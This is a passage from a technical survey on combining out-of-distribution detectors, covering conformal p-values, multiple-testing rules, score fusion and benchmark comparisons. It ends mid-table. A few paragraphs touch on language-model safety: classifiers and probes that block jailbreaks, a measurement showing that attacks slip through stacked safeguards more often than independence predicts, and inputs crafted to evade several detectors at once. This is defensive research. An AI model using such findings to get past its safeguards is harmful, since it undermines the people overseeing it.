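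Both patterns probably occur in OOD detection. Near-OOD images are hard for most detectors, which raises the joint miss rate, while reversals such as the one between the two NegLabel lists lower it. Mathematics alone does not determine which effect is larger, so finding out requires counting how often the detectors miss the same images.

Software engineers learned to make such measurements after a similar assumption failed. In multi-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will not coincide. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this hope and found that separately written versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

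Post-hoc detectors on one network have even more in common than those programs, because they all depend on the same weights. If the network gives an OOD image the same final features as an ordinary ID image, every detector that uses only those features, or the output computed from them, will treat the image as in-distribution, and combining such detectors can't help. A detector that uses earlier layers, such as Gram, might still detect it. Magesh and colleagues also conclude, by a different argument, that a detector should use more of the network than its final output.

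Work on language models gives some evidence that adding a different source of information helps more than adding a similar one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers systems that block attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules, reports only a modest gain from combining two separate classifiers of different sizes. Combining a classifier with a probe, which reads the model's internal activations, gained more, and the probe's predictions appeared to complement the classifier's. The researchers chose the weights for both kinds of pair on the test data, so both gains are probably overstated.

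Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a stack of seven such safeguards and found that their failures were not independent. In every comparison precise enough to tell, multiplying the separately measured failure rates underestimated how many attacks got through the whole stack. Differences in how easily the unprotected model complied with each harmful request explained much of the overlap. Controlling for these differences removed 71% of the association between failures in pairs of safeguards that did not include the separate guard model.

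This arithmetic assumes that inputs are not chosen to evade the detectors. An attacker can search for inputs that every layer misses, and the average miss rate is then a poor measure of the risk. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) found that small targeted changes to an image could defeat several strong OOD detectors. It also found that an attacker can target an average of several detectors as if it were a single detector, although the average was somewhat more robust.

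## Combining detectors as a multiple hypothesis test

Statisticians who test many hypotheses on the same data also have to divide one allowed false alarm rate among several tests. Several research groups have applied their methods to OOD detection. Each detector tests the hypothesis that the input is in-distribution (ID), and a rule combines the results into one decision while keeping the total false alarm rate below a chosen level. The earlier calculations with three detectors assumed normally distributed scores and independent detectors, but some of these rules require neither.

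### Conformal p-values

An energy of −7 and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 900 are not directly comparable. Conformal p-values put such scores on a common scale with the help of a calibration set, $n$ ID inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that played no part in training. The p-value of a test input $x$ on detector $k$ is the share of inputs, counting $x$ itself, that score at least as high as $x$:

$$\hat q_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s_k(x_j) \geq s_k(x)\}}{n+1}$$

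If exactly one of 19 calibration images scores at least as high as the test image, the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. An ID test image is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so, barring ties, its chance of landing in the top two is exactly 10%. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most $\alpha$ therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the scores. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so with 19 calibration images the test flags nothing when $\alpha$ is below 5%.

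The argument requires the calibration images and new ID images to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The network's training images don't qualify, because the network usually fits them more closely than new ones.

Limiting each detector's false alarm rate does not keep the combined rate at the same level. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) uses three detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and accepts an input only if all three accept it. As the paper notes, this gives no joint guarantee. The total false alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

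### The procedure of Magesh and colleagues

Magesh and colleagues combine $K$ conformal p-values with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The engineer chooses a total false alarm rate $\alpha$. For each new input, the system computes the $K$ p-values, sorts them from smallest to largest, and compares the $i$-th smallest with its own threshold:

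$$\hat q_{(i)} \leq \frac{\alpha\, i}{C(K)\,K}, \qquad C(K) = (1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{j}$$

The system flags the input if at least one p-value meets its threshold. The constant $\epsilon > 0$ is a safety margin that allows for the limited size of the calibration set.

In an example with three detectors, $\alpha = 5\%$, $\epsilon = 1$ and 999 calibration images, $C(3) \approx 3.67$. For one test input, 5, 8 and 40 calibration images score at least as high as the input on the three detectors, respectively.

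| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Threshold without $C(K)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.45% | 1.67% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.91% | 3.33% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 1.36% | 5.00% |

The second p-value just meets its threshold, so the system flags the input. The smallest p-value would not have been enough by itself.

The thresholds without $C(K)$ are those of the original 1995 procedure. They keep the total false alarm rate at $\alpha$ if the scores are independent, but some kinds of dependence can raise it. With two detectors and $\alpha = 5\%$, the original procedure flags an input if either p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%. In the worst case, the two p-values fall below 2.5% on different ID inputs, which produces 5% false alarms, and fall between 2.5% and 5% on the same ID inputs, which adds 2.5%. The total is 7.5%, or $1 + 1/2$ times $\alpha$. In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed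 that dividing the thresholds by the harmonic sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$ keeps the rate at or below $\alpha$ under every kind of dependence.

Real detectors are unlikely to depend on each other in this way, so the correction is often stricter than necessary. Bonferroni's simpler rule compares every p-value with $\alpha/K$ and is also valid under any dependence. With 11 detectors, $\alpha = 10\%$ and no safety margin, an input that looks unusual on only one detector is flagged if that detector's p-value is at most 0.91% under Bonferroni's rule, or at most 0.30% with the harmonic correction. The corrected procedure is more lenient only if at least four p-values are small. In the experiments of Magesh and colleagues, with both rules at a 10% false alarm rate, their procedure detected up to 3.5 percentage points more of the OOD images than Bonferroni's and never fewer. This suggests their OOD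 images usually looked unusual on several scores at once.

The procedure is not specific to images. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses it to detect made-up answers from language models, with a calibration set of prompts that do not lead to such answers.

### Two Gaussian scores worked through

The same procedure produces the detection rates given earlier for two independent scores that are standard normal on ID data. The original thresholds are valid because the scores are independent. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and one-sided tests, p-values of 2.5% and 5% correspond to scores of 1.96 and 1.645, so the system flags an input if either score exceeds 1.96 or both exceed 1.645. The first condition holds for 4.94% of ID inputs, and the second adds 0.06%, for a total of exactly 5%. The sum of the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt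 2$ on ID data, so its threshold is $1.645\sqrt 2 \approx 2.33$.

Suppose the OOD data move the two means to 3 and −3. The first score then exceeds 1.96 with probability $\Phi(3 - 1.96) \approx 85\%$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The second score adds almost nothing to this detection rate, and the sum still detects only 5% of the OOD data.

If both means move to 1 instead, each score exceeds 1.96 for 17% of OOD inputs, and at least one does for 31%. Inputs with both scores between 1.645 and 1.96 bring the total caught to 32%. The sum now has a mean of 2 and exceeds 2.33 for 41% of OOD inputs. An engineer who didn't know that the scores were independent would add the harmonic correction, which would lower the share caught by separate tests to 81% in the first case and 25% in the second.

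One-sided tests flag only high scores. If the OOD data lower both means to −1, separate tests flag 0.3% of them, compared with 5% of ID inputs. Real detectors can have a similar problem. For example, the surgical classifier in *OpenMIBOOD* was more confident about instruments from pig operations than about its own ID frames.

### The size of the calibration set

The guarantee for a conformal p-value holds on average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one set. For a given set of $n$ calibration images, the false alarm rate at level $\alpha$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 100 calibration images and $\alpha = 10\%$, about one set in 18 gives a false alarm rate above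 15%. With 1,600 images, fewer than one in 100 gives a rate above 12%.

Strict thresholds need more data, because the relative spread of the false alarm rate is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1\%$, even with 1,600 images, there is about a 3% chance that the rate exceeds 1.5%. This matters for combined detectors because they divide the total allowed false alarm rate into small parts.

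Magesh and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee for the calibration set actually in use. With a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of that set, the total false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. The condition is that for every rank $j$ from 1 to $K$,

$$I_{(1+\epsilon)\mu_j}(a_j,\; n+1-a_j) \geq 1 - \frac{\delta}{K^2}, \qquad a_j = \left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\alpha j}{C(K)\,K} \right\rfloor, \qquad \mu_j = \frac{a_j}{n+1},$$

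where $I_x(a,b)$ is the probability that a Beta variable with parameters $a$ and $b$ is at most $x$. In other words, a single detector's false alarm rate at each threshold must be very unlikely to exceed its expected value by a factor of more than $1 + \epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ reduces the number of images needed but makes the thresholds stricter.

For 11 scores with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10% and $\epsilon = 1$, the condition requires about 10,600 calibration images. Magesh and colleagues used 5,000, which is enough only with a larger $\epsilon$, and took them from the training set. If their pretrained networks were trained on those images, as is usual, exchangeability fails and the theorem does not strictly apply. Even so, the measured false alarm rates stayed within the bound in all four settings they checked.

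Bates and colleagues instead enlarge the p-values themselves so that they are valid for at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and $\delta = 10\%$, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%.

### What the combination detected

Magesh and colleagues combined the Mahalanobis and Gram scores of individual layers with the energy score, which gives 11 scores for a ResNet-34 and 9 for a DenseNet. CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across four OOD datasets (SVHN, ImageNet, iSUN and the scene dataset LSUN) at a 10% false alarm rate.

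| Method | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, final feature layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Energy | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| Naive averaging of all scores | 81.1–91.3% | 81.0–83.8% |
| Multiple testing of all scores | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

The combination has the highest minimum on both networks, and it varies much less across OOD datasets than any of the three single detectors. The naive averaging rule is a vote that flags an input when at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds.

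Much of the gain comes from using more layers rather than from mixing kinds of detector. On the ResNet-34, applying the multiple test to the five Mahalanobis scores alone detects between 96.9% and 98.1% of the images from ImageNet, iSUN and LSUN. Adding the Gram and energy scores helps mainly on SVHN, where it raises the detection rate from 87.9% to 97.1%. That is still valuable when the kind of OOD image isn't known in advance.

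The results are more mixed with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. Magesh and colleagues left out the energy score, which they expected to be unreliable with a hundred classes. The full combination was best in only three of eight cases. On the DenseNet, it detected 70.8% of SVHN images, while the Gram detector alone detected 77.9%.

Separate tests even made the Gram detector worse on the ResNet-34. Summing the Gram scores of all layers caught 71.6% to 83.2% of OOD images, depending on the dataset, but testing the same five scores separately caught only 53.7% to 74.4%. This is probably because these OOD images raise the scores of several layers slightly, which a sum detects better than separate tests do.

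### Combining the layers of one network

*A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that combines evidence from an entire convolutional network. Each layer has many channels, and each channel produces a grid of activations. The detector converts the highest activation in each grid into a p-value, treating both very high and very low maxima as unusual.

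They then merge the channels within each layer by Simes's rule, whose statistic is the smallest value of $m\,q_{(i)}/i$ over the $m$ sorted p-values. Flagging an input when this value is at most $\alpha$ gives the same decisions as the original Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To merge the layers, they use a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in 1925:

$$F = -2\sum_{l} \ln q_l$$

Here $q_l$ is the p-value of layer $l$. Fisher's method adds up moderate evidence from many tests, while Simes's rule can respond to one very small p-value. The order matters a good deal. Simes within layers and Fisher across them detected 96.4% of OOD images on average, compared with 90.1% the other way round. Haroush and colleagues infer that an OOD image leaves traces in many layers but perhaps in only a few channels of each. (Strong correlation between channels would also explain the result.)

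Their final step computes a conformal p-value for $F$ itself on held-out images. This makes the harmonic correction unnecessary, because the held-out values of $F$ already reflect any dependence between the layers. An engineer can set the threshold for any combined score the same way, including a plain sum. Controlling false alarms is therefore a weak reason to prefer one combination rule to another, and the choice should depend mostly on how many out-of-distribution images each rule detects.

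The benchmark had 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset, with a 5% false alarm rate. The full detector, which uses all layers, detected 96.4% of OOD inputs on average, while a version that used only one layer near the end of the network detected 64.7%. The full detector was best or tied for best in 10 of the 18 cases. Its lowest detection rate was 83.7%, compared with 80.4% for Gram and 41.9% for Mahalanobis. To make the results comparable with earlier work, Haroush and colleagues calibrated the detector on training images, so the guarantee does not apply. They report similar detection rates with a valid held-out set.

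More layers do not always help, because every test that doesn't respond to the OOD data adds noise to Fisher's sum and makes Simes's thresholds stricter. Haroush and colleagues expect early layers to be of little use when OOD images closely resemble the ID data, and they got better results on such images by giving the final layer more weight.

Their detector tests whether an image belongs to the class the network predicts, so it also tends to flag misclassified ID images. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the guarantee only limits the false alarm rate to $0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.05 = 9.75\%$. To restore the 5% limit, an engineer can compute a p-value for every class and flag an image only if the largest p-value is at most 5%.

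### Combining several pretrained networks

*Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022) applies one detector formula to several networks. Its method, ZODE, computes one p-value per network and combines these p-values with the original Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds.

The ZODE paper first shows why an alarm from any one network cannot be enough to flag an input as OOD if each network keeps its usual threshold. With seven CIFAR-10 networks that each accept 95% of ID images, this rule accepted only 69.9% of them, while ZODE accepted 95.0%. If the networks' false alarms were independent, the rule would accept $0.95^7 = 69.8\%$, so they were close to independent. On ImageNet, the same rule with five networks accepted 88.5%, well above the 77.4% that independence predicts, because the false alarms overlapped more.

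The theorem behind ZODE assumes that the networks' scores are independent. Its printed proof contains a mistake, since it gives a probability above 1 for two networks. The result is still correct and follows from a theorem that R. J. Simes published in 1986.

ZODE worked best with the nearest-neighbor detector. When about 95% of ID images passed, it let through an average of 3.8% of OOD images over five datasets, compared with 11.0% for the best of the seven networks alone. The gain was also large on near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, where ZODE let through 18.3%, compared with 38.8% for the best single network and 58.2% for the layer-based detector of Haroush and colleagues.

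On ImageNet, combining networks reduced the share of OOD images that passed from 36.5% for the best single network to 28.1%. Xue and colleagues chose the number of neighbors for four of the five networks by minimizing this same share, so the ImageNet figures are probably optimistic. Combining networks also takes more computation, because every new input has to go through five or seven of them, while detectors that share one network need only a single pass.

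### Fisher's method and dependent p-values

The standard threshold for Fisher's method comes from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per p-value, and it is valid only if the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that it fails when testing whether a batch of inputs contains any outliers. The p-values in the batch are dependent because they all come from the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every test input looks more unusual than it should.

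The correlation between any two p-values is only $1/(n+2)$, but its effect builds up over a large batch. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% rises to 20.5%. For one calibration set in ten, the rate exceeds 71.7%.

Running several detectors on a single input creates a different and often much stronger dependence, because all the scores come from the same image. The extreme case is 14 copies of one detector. Fisher's statistic $F$ is then $-28 \ln q$ and its standard 5% threshold is 41.3, so the system flags every input whose p-value $q$ is below $e^{-41.3/28}$, which includes about 23% of ID inputs.

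Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, deal with this dependence when they combine 14 different detectors. They use a correction that Morton Brown published in 1975, which replaces the standard chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one, $c\,\chi^2(k')$. The constants match the mean and variance of $F$ on ID data:

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{2\,\mathbb{E}[F]}, \qquad k' = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[F]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(F)}$$

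For 14 copies of one detector, $F$ has a mean of 28 and a variance of 784, so $c = 14$ and $k' = 2$. The corrected threshold brings the false alarm rate back to exactly 5%. For detectors that are neither copies nor independent, the correction is approximate. The correction moves the threshold without reordering the inputs, so it does not change AUROC.

Dadalto and colleagues tested the combination on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with eight OOD datasets. The last column of the table shows the furthest each method falls behind a dataset's best single detector. MaxCos, the best single detector on average, uses the cosine similarity between features and classes.

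| Method | Average AUROC | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 89.8% | 2.7 points |
| Mean p-value | 89.3% | 4.0 points |
| Simes's rule | 89.2% | 3.2 points |
| MaxCos | 88.4% | 8.6 points |
| ReAct | 87.4% | 7.6 points |

Fisher's method beats every individual detector on four of the eight datasets. On average it is only 1.4 points better than MaxCos, and its main advantage is that it doesn't do badly on any dataset. Most of this advantage doesn't depend on the choice of combination rule. Rescaling the raw scores to a common mean and standard deviation and then averaging them gives 89.3%, half a point less than Fisher's method. These results come from one network, and that difference is too small to establish that Fisher's method is better than averaging.

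Dadalto and colleagues also tried every subset of the 14 detectors. The best group of four (MaxCos, ReAct, relative Mahalanobis and GradNorm) had an average AUROC of 91.4%. GradNorm alone has the second-lowest average of all 14, so a weak detector can still add information that stronger ones lack. But the researchers picked this group by its test results, and nobody could have known in advance that it would do best.

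### A rule between adding and separate testing

Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, derive a rule for scores that OOD data can only raise. They convert each p-value into a value $u$ that is standard normal on ID data and high for unusual inputs. They then add up $g(u)$ over the detectors:

$$g(u) = \begin{cases} u^2/2 & \text{if } u \geq \eta \\ \eta u - \eta^2/2 & \text{if } u < \eta \end{cases}$$

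Here $\eta$ is a positive constant the engineer chooses beforehand. A high score contributes its square, whereas a low score subtracts only a little, so a low score from one detector cannot cancel a strong signal from another. The derivation treats the scores as independent, although Reehorst and Schniter do not expect that to hold in practice. The engineer can set the threshold using a held-out set, as with Haroush and colleagues' detector.

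The two-Gaussian example shows how the rules compare, with 5% false alarms throughout.

| Rule | Means of 3 and −3 | Means of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 5% | 41% |
| Fisher's method | 73% | 39% |
| Reehorst and Schniter, $\eta$ close to 0 | 83% | 36% |
| Separate tests | 85% | 32% |

Fisher's method and the new rule avoid the sum's failure in the first column and lose only a few points in the second. Reehorst and Schniter report that their rule detected more out-of-distribution inputs than Fisher's method, Simes's rule, Bonferroni's rule and a plain sum of the $u$ values. Their experiments used networks trained to match altered copies of the same image.

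### What the guarantees leave out

These guarantees limit false alarms but don't guarantee detection. Magesh and colleagues state that a detection guarantee is impossible without prior information about the OOD data. A detector that scored every input at random would satisfy the same false alarm guarantee, and with a 5% false alarm rate it would catch 5% of OOD inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that strict control of false alarms often reduces detection, and instead uses conformal methods to create artificial outliers for training.

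The limit on false alarms also applies to the average over all ID inputs. Suppose one class, such as a rare disease in a medical classifier, makes up 1% of the ID data. A system could flag every image of that class and still meet a 5% limit, because those false alarms add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

The guarantee also fails when the ID data drift, for instance after a hospital replaces a scanner, because the new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose the change raises every ID score by half a standard deviation. A single detector with a 5% false alarm rate would then flag 12.6% of ID inputs. Ten independent detectors that split that 5% between them would flag more than 17%, because the same shift increases the false alarm rate proportionally more when the threshold is stricter. Recalibrating on new images would restore the guarantee, but someone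 would first have to check that they are all in-distribution.

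## Fusing several scores into one

Many combined detectors merge the scores directly into one number, without the hypothesis tests. A threshold set on held-out ID data still controls false alarms, whatever the merging rule. The rule affects which inputs score above that threshold.

### Averaging, voting and multiplying

The simplest rule puts the scores on a common scale and averages them:

$$s_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k(x), \qquad z_k(x) = \frac{s_k(x)-m_k}{d_k}$$

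Here $m_k$ and $d_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of detector $k$'s score on ID data, so $z_k = 2$ means the score is two standard deviations above the ID mean. A majority vote ignores the size of the scores. Each detector has its own threshold, and the system flags an input if at least half the detectors do.

Three made-up inputs show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose three detectors have independent, standard normal scores on ID data, and each rule's threshold is set so that it flags 5% of ID inputs. Averaging then flags an input if its mean score is above 0.95, and voting flags it if at least two scores are above about 1.10. A rule that flags an input when any detector does so requires a score above 2.12. The last column multiplies the three scores' percentiles, where a score's percentile is the share of ID inputs with a lower score, and flags products above 0.44.

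| Standardized scores | Average | Majority vote | Any one detector | Product of percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | flag | accept | flag | accept |
| 1.2, 1.2, −1 | accept | flag | accept | accept |
| 1, 1, 1 | flag | accept | accept | flag |

The vote accepts the first input because only one detector flags it, and the size of that detector's score doesn't count. On the second input, the −1 pulls the average down to 0.47, although two detectors give the input fairly high scores. The third input falls just short of every threshold in the vote, but its three mildly high scores raise the average enough to flag it.

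Multiplying scores can have opposite effects, depending on what they measure. If they measure how unusual an input is, as percentiles do, one low score can cancel an alarm. If they measure how normal it is, as the p-values in Fisher's method do, one score near zero can raise an alarm by itself. Fisher's method flags the first input in the table and accepts the other two.

### Modeling the scores jointly

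A plain average takes no account of how the scores vary together. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, compare the majority vote with three rules that can. The first uses the joint cumulative distribution, which is the share of the $n$ calibration inputs that score no higher than the test input on any detector:

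$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{j : s_k(x_j) \leq s_k(x) \text{ for every } k\}$$

The system flags inputs for which this share is high. If a test image scores above 99% of the calibration images on one detector but only 60% on the other, the share is at most 60%. With two independent detectors and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is about 70%, so the system accepts any input that scores below the 70th percentile on either detector. The rule therefore works poorly when only one detector responds to the OOD data.

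Counting also becomes unreliable with many scores, because few calibration inputs are high on all of them. The second rule therefore replaces the count with a formula. It models the distribution of each score separately, which gives values $u_1, \dots, u_K$ between 0 and 1, and joins them with a function called a copula. For pairs of detectors, Novello and colleagues chose the Frank copula:

$$C(u_1,u_2) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\left(1 - \frac{a(u_1)\,a(u_2)}{a(1)}\right), \qquad a(u) = 1-e^{-\theta u}$$

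The parameter $\theta$ measures how strongly the two scores depend on each other. The formula approaches the product $u_1u_2$ as $\theta$ approaches 0, and the smaller of $u_1$ and $u_2$ as $\theta$ grows.

For larger sets of scores, Novello and colleagues were surprised to find that the independent copula, which is the product $u_1u_2\cdots u_K$, did best. The best model for each score was also the crudest, a uniform distribution, which amounts to rescaling the score linearly between its lowest and highest ID values. With these choices, the copula method reduces to multiplying the rescaled scores.

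The third rule extends the idea of a quantile to several scores. A score of 3 is more extreme than a score of 2, but it is less clear whether the pair (3, 0) is more extreme than (2, 2). The method places reference points on nested quarter circles with radii up to 1, or on the corresponding parts of spheres when there are more than two scores. An optimal transport plan then matches these points to the calibration inputs' scores with the smallest possible total squared distance. Each calibration input gets the average radius of the points matched to it, and a new input gets the average radius of its five nearest calibration inputs. Inputs with a large radius count as unusual.

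Novello and colleagues require that raising one score never cancels an alarm. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret and Noël, 2023) instead fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to the scores of existing detectors. An input can then be unusual because its combination of scores is rare, even if no score is high. For example, if two standardized scores have a correlation of 0.9 on ID data and are modeled by a single Gaussian, the pair (2, −2) is far less likely than (2, 2), even though its average is 0 rather than 2.

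That flexibility could help with OOD inputs that receive suspiciously low scores, such as the robotic instruments in *OpenMIBOOD*. It could also cause false alarms on ID images that are unusually easy to classify. Guille-Escuret and Noël tested detectors on five kinds of shift, including new classes. Existing detectors did well on new classes but were inconsistent on the rest, while the mixture was more consistent and performed better overall.

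### Gains from combining 28 detectors

Novello and colleagues started with 28 detectors, many of them output scores paired with ReAct, ASH or SCALE. They tested combinations on OpenOOD's benchmarks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. They used a quarter of the ID test images to calibrate the merging rules, another quarter to help choose the detectors, and the remaining half for the final test.

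They could not try every set of detectors, so they compared three ways to search. The first tried all 378 pairs. The second drew 1,000 random sets of at most four detectors and used logistic regression to estimate which detectors contributed most to a high AUROC. The third, beam search, started with the three best single detectors, tried adding every other detector to each, kept the three best sets, and repeated this until the sets had four members. All three compared sets using half of the benchmark's OOD images, so the engineer would need examples of the kind of OOD data that the system will meet.

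For each benchmark, the table compares the AUROC of the best single detector with the lowest and highest AUROC among the twelve combinations of merging rule and search.

| Benchmark | Best single detector | Its AUROC | Combined detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 near | Nearest neighbors | 90.7% | 90.2–91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 far | Gram | 93.3% | 95.6–96.8% |
| CIFAR-100 near | GEN | 80.4% | 80.3–82.2% |
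| CIFAR-100 far | Gram | 86.6% | 88.0–90.7% |
| ImageNet-200 near | Entropy | 83.8% | 83.8–88.3% |
| ImageNet-200 far | Energy with SCALE | 93.0% | 94.2–95.8% |

Entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and GEN is a generalized version of entropy. The single-detector baseline is hard to beat because the detector it uses changes between benchmarks, and no fixed detector would match it on all of them.

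The gain over the best single detector ranges from −0.5 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD to +4.5 on ImageNet-200 near-OOD. Novello and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that every search finds a set that improves on the best single detector on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the pair search and the beam search at best tie with it, whichever merging rule they use. Across all benchmarks, five of the 72 combined results are below the best single detector, and seven equal it.

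The best single detectors average an AUROC of 88.0% over the six benchmarks. The four merging rules average between 89.1% and 89.5% with the best pairs, and between 89.8% and 90.2% with the sets chosen by logistic regression. The copula does slightly better than the vote, but the choice of rule makes little difference on these benchmarks.

The choice of detectors can matter more. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD, the sets chosen by logistic regression reach 87.1% to 88.3%, while those from the other two searches reach 83.8% to 85.6%. This is likely because beam search, unlike random sampling, starts with the best single detectors and can miss a group whose members are unimpressive on their own.

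Even so, one of the sets that beam search chose for this benchmark includes ODIN with ASH, which has the lowest AUROC of the 28 detectors, at 58.89%. GradNorm was a similar case in the test by Dadalto and colleagues. Most of the other chosen sets combine output-based detectors with feature-based ones. For example, the search paired energy with nearest neighbors on CIFAR-10 near-OOD.

Novello and colleagues also used substitute OOD data to draw up a shortlist for engineers who have no real examples. For ImageNet-200, the substitutes were images from the other 800 ImageNet classes. The best sets on the shortlist kept much of the gain on near-OOD images, with AUROCs of up to 86.9%. On far-OOD images, however, seven of the twelve combinations did worse than the best single detector. The substitutes are ordinary photographs of ImageNet classes, so they probably resemble the near-OOD images more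 than the far-OOD ones. The researchers still used real OOD images to pick the winner from each shortlist, so an engineer without such images should expect somewhat worse results.

### More scores and larger gaps

Novello and colleagues limited the sets to four detectors because adding more did not seem to raise AUROC and sometimes lowered it. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) reports a similar limit for a different kind of combination, which has four components. The first two are a SCALE score and a ViM score computed from features adjusted by VRA, a refinement of ReAct. The third measures closeness to the average features of each class. The fourth checks whether the classifier predicts the class whose average is closest.

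The combination multiplies factors that measure normality, so one very low factor can be enough to flag an image as OOD. The agreement check adds information because the two class predictions agree much less often on OOD images. With a ViT, they agree on 90% of ImageNet images but on only 43% to 66% of images in four OOD datasets.

The table shows the share of OOD images each method wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. The ImageNet figures are averages over four datasets and the CIFAR figures over six. BiT is a convolutional network.

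| ID dataset and network | Multi-Method Ensemble | Best single method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, BiT | 27.57% | 33.19% (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT | 26.14% | 27.14% (VRA) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 15.60% | 16.48% (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 28.96% | 38.36% (ViM) |

The gains over the best single method are uneven, and the best single method differs between models. ASH is the runner-up on BiT but accepts 93.76% of OOD images on the ViT. SCALE is the steadiest alternative on ImageNet, accepting 35.94% and 27.67% on the two models. The printed results for VRA on BiT are identical to those for ReAct on every dataset, which looks like a copying error, so that baseline needs checking.

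Adding a fifth score did not help on the ViT. Adding GEN raised the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 26.14% to 29.77%, and two other additions left it almost unchanged. GEN depends only on the classifier's output, which the SCALE score already uses.

Rakotoarivony also offers a proof that multiplying scores separates ID from OOD data at least as well as the best single score. It measures separation by the difference in average score:

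$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[S] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[S]$$

Here higher scores mean more normal inputs. The proof assumes that the scores have at least as high a covariance on ID data as on OOD data. It expands the average of the product,

$$\mathbb{E}[S_1S_2] = \mathbb{E}[S_1]\,\mathbb{E}[S_2] + \operatorname{Cov}(S_1,S_2),$$

and concludes that $V(S_1S_2) \geq V(S_1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[S_2]$. Rescaling $S_2$ so that its OOD average is at least 1 then gives $V(S_1S_2) \geq V(S_1)$.

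However, a larger difference in averages need not mean better detection. Multiplying a score by ten makes the difference ten times as large without reordering any inputs. Suppose $S_1$ is always 2 on ID data and 1 on OOD data, which gives an AUROC of 100%. Let $S_2$ be independent noise that equals 1 or 4 with equal probability. The proof's assumptions hold, and multiplying the scores raises the difference from 1 to 2.5. But the product is 2 or 8 on ID data and 1 or 4 on OOD data, so its AUROC is only 75%. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof.

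### Scores built on the same features

If extra scores often add little, one explanation is that they repeat what the first ones already measure. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, argue that scores computed from the same features tend to fail together. They split an input's feature vector into two perpendicular parts, using the weight vector $w$ of the predicted class:

$$h(x) = h_\parallel + h_\perp, \qquad h_\parallel = \frac{h(x)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

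The first part determines the logit of the predicted class. The second part doesn't affect that logit, but Yang and colleagues found that it tends to point in a typical direction within each class. An OOD image may receive the same high logit while its second part points elsewhere. Their detector, CORE, standardizes the energy score and the second part's cosine similarity to the typical direction, then adds them.

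The table compares CORE with two older methods that combine scores. NNGuide multiplies an energy-based score by the input's similarity to its nearest training neighbors. ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbor distance. In the first five rows, the detectors that need training features could use only about 13 training images per class on ImageNet, but all training images on CIFAR-100. In the last two rows, they could use all training images. The figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over eight OOD datasets for each network.

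| Detector | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT | ImageNet, Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
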